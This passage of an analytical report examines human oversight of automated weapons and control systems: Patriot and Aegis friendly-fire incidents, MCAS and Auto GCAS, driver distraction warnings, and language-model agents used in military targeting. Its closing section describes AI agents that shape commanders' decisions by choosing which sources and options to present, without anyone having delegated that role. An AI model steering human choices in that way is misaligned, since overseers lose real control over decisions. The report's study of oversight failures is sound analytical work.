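The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

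Several things should have identified the Tornado as friendly:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | Engineers had written them to fit anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado matched them |
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the aircraft's had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit did not show it |
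| Unencrypted IFF | Every coalition aircraft used it, but the battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Links to other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Flight routes | The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |

The crew checked the computer's classification but learned almost nothing new, because they relied on the lack of an IFF reply, which was already one of the reasons the software had classified the Tornado as a missile. A view of the wider air traffic would have been independent evidence, and the board thought it would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

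Waiting would probably have helped too, since the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms.

A person seems to have authorised the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. The British summary describes the Patriot crew launching the missile, and CSET reports that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a soldier confirmed the wrong identification. If so, having a human in the loop did not prevent the deaths, even though that person followed the rules.

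### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala. He was flying an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last email home he had listed the dangers over Iraq, and UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns.

Commanders had by then added a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a second look. Hawley describes how it failed:

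1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point. There was no missile there, and it homed in on White's aircraft.

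This is a clear case of mode confusion, in which an operator gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for failing to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging the director with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them.

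Accounts of the false track differ. According to US Central Command's summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the batteries mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. In *Blue On Blue*, a Dallas television report that relies largely on unnamed sources, Riggs (2004) adds that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may never be settled.

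Riggs also writes that the symbol looked more convincing to the soldiers than earlier false tracks. Several batteries seemed to be following the same missile, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The agreement between batteries was weaker confirmation than it appeared, because they had the same type of radar and were working in the same interference. They could therefore make the same error, as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs could.

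The target's flight data would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The soldiers had to press a tab to see the data, and the interceptors launched before anyone pressed it. Moments later, soldiers in another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for White's wingman change to that of a missile. They received orders to fire, but they were further away and had more time, so their officers checked the flight data and held their fire. If Riggs's sources are right, human supervision worked in that battery, with similar soldiers and the same equipment, because the supervisors had time to check the data.

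### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. The first column below is an invented heavy attack, and the second uses the numbers from Iraq:

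| | Heavy attack | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 500 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| Missiles that the software labels as missiles | 500 | 9 |
| Friendly flights that it labels as missiles | 1 | 41 |
| Share of "missiles" that are friendly | 0.2% | 82% |

A soldier who trusts every label will almost never be wrong in the heavy attack, but would be wrong four times out of five in Iraq with the same software. The same arithmetic made most of Michigan's sepsis alerts false. This is a form of distribution shift, since the traffic changed while the rules stayed the same. To keep friendly flights down to one in ten of those labeled hostile, the software could mistake no more than one friendly flight in 41,000.

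The real system did better than the example. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The share was that high even though Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 friendly flights, which means more than 99.99 per cent of those flights were safe from it.

Testers could hardly have found an error this rare. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal errors in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. To show beforehand, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have needed about three million correct classifications in a row, in traffic and interference like those over Iraq.

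But the Army had warnings. Weeks before the invasion, Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, and the Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

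### What supervising a machine does to people

The usual explanation for the Patriot crews' behaviour is automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. Another is complacency, which means checking less after a long run of success. Soldiers can become complacent during a quiet month at a screen, and Hawley thinks the whole Army became complacent after 1991. It gave operators less training and put less experienced crews in charge because it assumed a more automatic system needed less expertise.

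In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why that assumption is wrong. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases, such as an ambiguous track or a failure that no designer foresaw. Handling these cases takes skill that comes from practice, but the machine now does the work that used to provide it. Designers also install automation because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly.

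Hawley found the same pattern in Patriot. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. They cannot watch closely for long when nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it before they can intervene. The operators who shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide.

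Supervisors can rehearse known emergencies in simulators, but they are most needed in extreme situations that trainers have trouble staging. Their skills can also fade without practice, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests for doctors.

None of this proves that bias caused the shootdowns. Even a completely sceptical crew facing the Tornado would have had the same faulty IFF, missing codes and weak radio link, and little evidence to support its doubts. Bias better explains why crews kept trusting the system after weeks of false tracks, but they were also under orders, in a war in which commanders expected chemical warheads.

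### The Navy's different approach

The Navy's Aegis system protects ships with similar technology and can also identify a target and fire on it without human input. CSET compared how the two services use their systems and found that the Army had relied more on automation, and less on human operators, than the Navy had.

Part of the difference is technical. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic functions separately, such as one that sends IFF signals to everything in a chosen area and another that assigns identities. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence a decision. The rest of the difference is organisational. On Aegis, several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that the IFF equipment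 may well be faulty.

The same manual requires them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. An Aegis crew might therefore also have fired on a Tornado that was a minute away and not replying.

Giving people the larger role has also led to disaster. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. More trust in the system would have saved the airliner, even though too much trust in the Patriot may have contributed to White's death.

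A more recent case closely resembles the Patriot shootdowns. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It mistook one for an incoming missile and destroyed it, according to The Washington Times (2025), and narrowly missed another, but nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done little about repeated identification friend or foe (IFF) faults. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The Navy's summary, from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the incident to too little training together and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser willing to challenge a mistaken decision.

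These incidents cannot show which service has the safer policy, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system tracked or for how long. They do suggest that giving humans a larger role offers little protection when IFF and data links fail.

### Who relies on AI too much

Researchers also can't separate the effect of an operator's knowledge from everything else that went wrong in an accident, but they can in an experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. They asked people to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI, and examined what made people rely on that advice.

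They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would come closest to trusting it the right amount. The results followed this pattern. Those with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice, automation bias appeared at somewhat higher levels of knowledge, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

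Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. The second result suggests that a certificate could weaken a safeguard it assumes, the operator's scrutiny, because an operator who knows that experts have approved a system has less reason to check it. Horowitz and Kahn had expected people to rely more on an aid if they heard that it had been tested more.

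The experiment is large and covers far more than the usual American volunteers, but its subjects were members of the public answering a survey. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is acceptable because identifying aircraft is a job for junior personnel and there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Their argument is plausible for the basic tendency, but less so for a soldier who has drilled on one system for months and believes a missile is about to hit him. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing when Patriot's software makes mistakes.

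### Training, displays and slower firing

Almost everyone recommends better training. The curve suggests that it must be thorough, since a short course could move people from distrust to overconfidence. The Army changed its training after 2003. Hawley reports that trainees now practise incidents like those in Iraq and learn to question the system's identifications. But the courses are hardly longer, and soldiers still move to other jobs before they become expert. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews made the same kinds of mistake, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. His evidence comes from long observation without a control group, but it still counts against the claim that the new training solved the problem.

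The Defense Science Board wanted new displays and software that would give operators more control. In the F/A-18 case, for example, an obvious change would be to show a target's speed next to its symbol instead of behind a tab. There is weaker evidence that displaying the machine's reasons would help. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians diagnosed patients less accurately when they had help from a deliberately biased AI. When explanations accompanied the AI's output, their accuracy was still 9.1 percentage points lower than without the AI.

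Designers could look for such problems earlier. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests listing every point at which a person and a machine exchange information and asking how each exchange could go wrong. For example, advice might change too often or take too long to understand. For Patriot, the list would have included the order to bring launchers to ready. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary air traffic control system and does not test whether it finds faults that other methods miss.

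Slowing the weapon down has the poorest record. Commanders put the launchers on standby to gain time to think, and the extra step created the confusion that led to White's death. Operators can also start giving approval out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a radiation therapy machine that stopped so often with meaningless error messages that its operators pressed "proceed" dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses. Patriot crews fired far too seldom to form that habit, but operators who approve a long series of suggested targets could.

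After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Patriot fired at nothing else during the campaign. The rule may have prevented further friendly fire, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the campaign didn't test whether a battery operating under it could stop one in time.

The best-supported remedies rely less on the operator. The British board concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Its inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning whenever the equipment fails. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. It was puzzled that the military had never properly repaired the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises. The military standard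 ranks measures like these above training because they remove causes of the mistake. They might not have saved White if the soldiers were firing at a track that wasn't an aircraft.

### When people are too slow

Hawley, a well-informed critic of automatic defence, accepts that there is also a good case for it. In a saturation attack, an enemy fires so many missiles at once that people cannot deal with them one by one. Riggs says Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or about 60 kilometres a minute. If 20 of them arrive in the same minute, an operator has three seconds for each. Operators who distrust the system and insist on approving every shot could then get many people killed.

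Patriot also did its main job in 2003, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and no ballistic missile caused casualties or damage. The software could also hold fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokeswoman who said that Patriot did not engage six other missiles because of where they were going to land.

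Firing may even be reasonable when the target is probably friendly. Suppose that a real missile would kill 20 soldiers if the crew held fire, that a friendly aircraft carries two people, and that p is the probability that the track is a missile. Holding fire would kill 20p people on average, and firing would kill 2(1 − p). Firing therefore kills fewer people whenever p is above 2/22, or about 9 per cent. In the Iraq column of the earlier table, 18 per cent of the "missiles" were real, so a crew that knew this and cared only about saving lives would still fire, even though it would usually hit a friendly aircraft.

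Telling such a crew to be less trusting would achieve little, because it needs information that distinguishes real missiles from mislabelled aircraft. If checking the target's speed identified 99 per cent of the mislabelled aircraft and never rejected a real missile, the 41 friendly flights in the example would fall to 0.4, and about 96 per cent of the remaining tracks would be missiles. The software could check the speed itself in less time than a soldier takes to press a tab, so better automation may be part of the remedy.

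The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve many missiles and many friendly aircraft at the same time, which is a harder problem. The same crew would have to let the system fire automatically at missiles while using their own judgement about aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot, although a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission.

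## Systems that take control from the pilot: Auto GCAS and MCAS

Patriot crews could stop their system from firing, but in some aircraft, software monitors the flight and can move the controls without the pilot's agreement. Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, pulls an F-16 away from the ground. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

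Neither system has a learned component. Auto GCAS is designed on the assumption that a capable pilot would already have pulled up by the time it takes control, while MCAS was designed on the assumption that a capable pilot would correct its mistakes within seconds.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on something else or have blacked out in a hard turn. The US Air Force estimates that such accidents cause 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and 26 per cent of F-16 losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Auto GCAS guards against them by repeating a short calculation:

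1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard.
2. Compare that path with a stored digital map of the terrain.
3. If the path clears the terrain, do nothing.
4. If the path is about to touch the terrain, take control, fly the recovery and hand the aircraft back.

This is runtime assurance with a human pilot in place of the learned agent.

Auto GCAS waits because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 250 metres per second and needs 1,000 metres to recover. An alert pilot might pull up at 1,500 metres to leave some height to spare. The system waits until almost 1,000, which gives the pilot about two more seconds. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then has probably blacked out or not noticed the danger, so the system doesn't have to measure whether the pilot is conscious. But as in the earlier altitude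 example, waiting leaves little height to absorb an error in the map or the altimeter.

Fighter Sweep reports that Auto GCAS saved one student pilot by starting a recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. An aircraft at that speed covers 8,760 feet in about eight seconds, and a pilot who has blacked out can easily stay incapacitated for longer.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* lists three requirements for such a system in order of priority. It must do no harm, not interfere unless a collision is imminent, and avoid collisions with the ground.

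This order makes sense because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and a needless pull-up can itself distract or disorient them. Suppose one version would prevent 99 per cent of crashes, but a fifth of pilots find it so annoying that they switch it off. It would then prevent only about 79 per cent overall. A version that intervenes less often and prevents 95 per cent would do better if it stayed on in every aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The engineers worked out what counts as a nuisance using a recovery system that the pilot activates.

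Pilots can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. This protects them from a mistaken recovery, but a disoriented pilot could also override a correct one.

### Twelve pilots

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. If the Air Force's estimate is also right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

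The saves are strong evidence that Auto GCAS is worth having, since most of these pilots would probably have died without it, but they are much weaker evidence for the 98 per cent figure. Even if the system had worked in every emergency, 11 successes in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it works at least 76 per cent of the time. A real success rate would also require counts of the crashes it failed to prevent and of unnecessary pull-ups, and AFRL publishes neither.

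The record also took a long time to build. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests of the F-16 system from 2009. AFRL reports that the Air Force fielded the system on Block 40 and 50 F-16s in 2014. It moved to the F-35 in 2019.

Transport aircraft need a different design because they can't pull up as sharply as fighters, so a climb straight ahead may not clear a ridge. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes tests of versions for heavy aircraft that compare three or five escape paths. In July 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for certifying Auto GCAS on small civil aircraft, whose pilots have far less training than Air Force pilots.

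### What MCAS did

Boeing designed MCAS to counter an aerodynamic effect of the 737 MAX's engines, not to supervise pilots. The engines were larger than those on the plane's predecessor, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail.

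MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

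The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights with a faulty sensor:

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | The crew used the cutout switches and finished the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it until the last few times. All 189 people aboard died |
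| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | The crew appear to have used the cutout switches, but with the nose still trimmed down, and later to have switched the motor back on. MCAS acted again, and all 157 people aboard died |

The first two flights used the same aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of the first flight recognised what was happening, but the next day's crew had no extra pilot to help them.

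### Four seconds

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over 1 degree in those four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that easily.

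During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the most it could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). This made the pilot's speed much more important. The table assumes the same rate of movement under both limits:

| Time before the pilot responds | Movement with a limit of 0.6° | Movement with a limit of 2.5° |
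|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, as Boeing assumed | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 8 seconds | 0.6° | 2.2° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The old limit would have stopped the stabiliser after about two seconds, before anyone expected the pilot to react. Under the new limit, the stabiliser could keep moving while the pilot reacted, so a pilot who took twice as long as Boeing assumed had to correct twice the movement.

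Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to Malaysiakini's account of the Indonesian report. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took 10 seconds, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). The test pilot apparently judged the result "catastrophic", a word ASIS International's *Congressional Report on 737s* quotes from the committee. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is very critical of both Boeing and the FAA, but a measured response time doesn't depend on their opinion of either.

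The four-second figure had little evidence behind it. The joint reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA's figures, and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots also have an advantage over airline pilots because they know what is about to fail.

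### One failure, several alarms

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier, but nothing else was wrong.

In the real flights, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Each warning could send the crew to a different checklist. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment had covered the combined effect of these warnings.

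Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement of the stabiliser as a runaway, a known fault for which they had a procedure. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds, stopped when the pilot used the switches, and started again five seconds later. That pattern may not have looked like a runaway, and the Lion Air crews could not have read about MCAS in the operating manual, because Boeing had removed it from the draft. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash and four months before the Ethiopian one, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and included instructions to follow the runaway procedure.

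The missing test cases had a more general cause in the rules for certifying modified aircraft, which concentrate on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. Boeing certified the MAX under these rules, as a modified version of an older 737. The angle-of-attack sensors were in neither group, because they hadn't changed and MCAS didn't affect them, even though they had a large effect on MCAS. The joint reviewers recommended adding a third group, the parts that affect the changed parts.

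### How the hazard stayed "major"

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating determined how reliable the equipment had to be. It assumed that pilots would respond as expected, and this assumption in effect took the place of a second sensor.

Later evidence could have changed the rating, but several steps in the analysis prevented this:

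- **The software changed and the assessment did not.** The joint reviewers found no safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing thought the high-speed case was the critical one.
- **A worse case hid the real one.** Boeing analysed the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis for MCAS, and nobody examined a single false reading separately.
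- **Each activation counted as a fresh start.** Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each movement before the next.

Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests included movement to MCAS's full limit, and that it repeated the evaluation after expanding the system in March 2016. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees of movement at low speed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but according to both, the tests left out the alarms.

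The assessment also used a questionable multiplication. Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" outside normal flight, which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the equipment's probability of failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions, so the equipment could fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. The joint reviewers said this was not standard practice. The multiplication is reasonable only if the same failure is much less serious in normal flight, but both crashes began in an ordinary climb after take-off.

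### How much the crews' actions explain

An airliner has to be safe with the pilots whom airlines actually employ, even if there is a case for blaming the crews. One of the three crews brought its aircraft home, so the fault was survivable, and the Indonesian report criticises Lion Air's pilots and maintenance as well as Boeing. But the crew that coped had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and relying on pilots to correct a fault is a very poor safeguard if only one crew in three does so. The NTSB left the pilots' actions to the accident investigations and argued that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

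### What an assessor should ask for

When a machine can override a person, an assessor needs evidence that it detects the right condition. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's path, which it can measure fairly well, to detect that a pilot is in trouble. MCAS relied on one sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a problem on all three flights, since their readings differed by 20 degrees or more. The comparison wouldn't have shown which sensor was right, but MCAS could have stayed inactive when they disagreed. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

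The assessor also needs a rate of false interventions, measured in ordinary service, and an analysis of their possible effects. A single needless pull-up by Auto GCAS may be harmless at altitude, but MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down for as long as the sensor was wrong.

An override has to work in the situation the automation has already created. On the Ethiopian flight, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down. They also disconnected the trim motor, so the crew could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and the aircraft gets further out of trim. The joint reviewers found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force, so a test in it could not have shown whether a crew was strong enough to turn the wheel.

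The trials should include every alarm that the failure would cause, and the pilots shouldn't know what is coming. They also need many pilots. If 10 out of 10 respond in time, as many as 26 per cent of all pilots might still fail to, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99 per cent would respond in time takes 299 successes in a row. Few manufacturers will run 299 surprise trials for every fault, which is a good reason to design systems that don't depend on a quick response.

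American law now bars the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, according to a summary by the FAA. Deciding which assumptions are realistic has taken longer. An industry working group covered response times and the choice of representative pilots in GAMA (2023). GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (December 2025) gives guidance on that choice.

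### Cars that watch the driver

The same questions apply to driver distraction warnings, which use machine learning and will reach millions of people. EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires them in newly approved car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. Typically, a camera faces the driver and a neural network estimates where the driver is looking. The warning system doesn't take control of the car, so a false alarm is far less dangerous than a false MCAS command, but it can happen much more often.

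The European Commission's 2023 technical rules define distraction by the direction and length of a glance. The car must warn a driver who keeps looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. On a motorway at 130 km/h, a car travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds.

A rule like this is easy to test by having someone look down at a chosen spot and timing the warning. The test shows that the system can detect a deliberate stare by that person in that light, but it tells us little about how often the system will wrongly warn drivers who wear sunglasses, sit unusually high or drive into a low sun. The rule also won't catch drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else, because it only covers where they look.

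False warnings can outnumber correct ones for the same reason as with the sepsis alarm. If a driver glances away from the road 300 times an hour, and the system mistakes one glance in 300 for a long look down, it will give one false warning an hour. If the driver really looks down for too long once every five hours, five warnings out of six will be false.

Drivers may then switch the warning off, as evidence from older driver aids suggests. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2018 that, among cars brought to dealers for service, 93 per cent had their front-crash prevention switched on, but only 51 per cent had their lane-departure warning or lane-keeping system on. Lane systems react to many small drifts that drivers consider harmless, much as a distraction warning may react to harmless glances. But the study did not cover distraction warnings,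 so the share of drivers who switch those off may differ.

European drivers can silence the distraction warning, but it comes back on the next time they start the car, so a driver who silences it once in irritation doesn't disable it permanently. The reset doesn't reduce false alarms, and a driver annoyed by them can silence the warning at the start of every trip. The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with the same problem by making the system intervene less.

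To test whether the European warnings work, researchers would need to know how often the warnings are wrong, how often drivers silence them, and whether drivers look at the road more when the warnings are on. Cars could record much of this, but for privacy reasons the regulation forbids the systems from recording continuously or keeping more data than they need for their task. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from studies with volunteers, who know someone is watching them drive.

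## AI agents and language models in military command

ACAS Xu can issue only five advisories, and a table gives the right one for every situation. An AI agent in a military headquarters can write its own queries to search any database it has access to, pass work to other programs and propose a plan that no officer had considered. There is no table to check that plan against, so an agent is much harder to certify than a learned component that only steers a vehicle.

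Most agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A surrounding program turns the model's output into actions. It runs the searches specified in the output, returns the results to the model, stores notes for later and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

US forces already use a language model to help select targets, and the Pentagon is now adding agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current test methods can show that agents are fit for this work. They concluded that the methods cannot support a broad claim about how such a system will behave but may support narrower ones.

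### Maven and Agent Network

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. When the United States attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, its Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's language model, Claude. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets this way in the first 24 hours, a figure they take from the Washington Post. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

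Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly and that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. How effectively people can use that authority depends on how much time they have to review each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a careful review took half an hour, reviewing them all would take 21 people working round the clock. Staff can review some targets before a war starts. But according to a book that Kane and Chaudhry cite, the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, which would take more than 100 people to review at the same pace.

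Agent Network, which the Pentagon (now called the Department of War) launched on 25 June 2026, is meant to go further. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, which supplies software that coordinates agents. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. It also promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, but in the announcement it doesn't name any tests or say what result would count as a pass.

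AI agents influence a commander's decision before the commander chooses among the options. The agents determine which sources to search and which findings to present, and commanders are unlikely to choose an option they are never shown. Richard and colleagues argue that this gives the agents part of the decision, often without anyone having chosen to delegate it.

Agents are also spreading beyond Agent Network. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who does not work on that programme described the enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

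### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that 123 children were killed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

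The Pentagon opened its own investigation, but had not released it when Bloomberg described the findings. What follows therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They blamed a series of preventable lapses:

- **An old record.** The site had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that walls, separate entrances and a playground had since appeared. An analyst noted some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.
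- **Little time.** The order for an overwhelming air assault left staff less time to check targets. With Maven's help, they condensed into minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.
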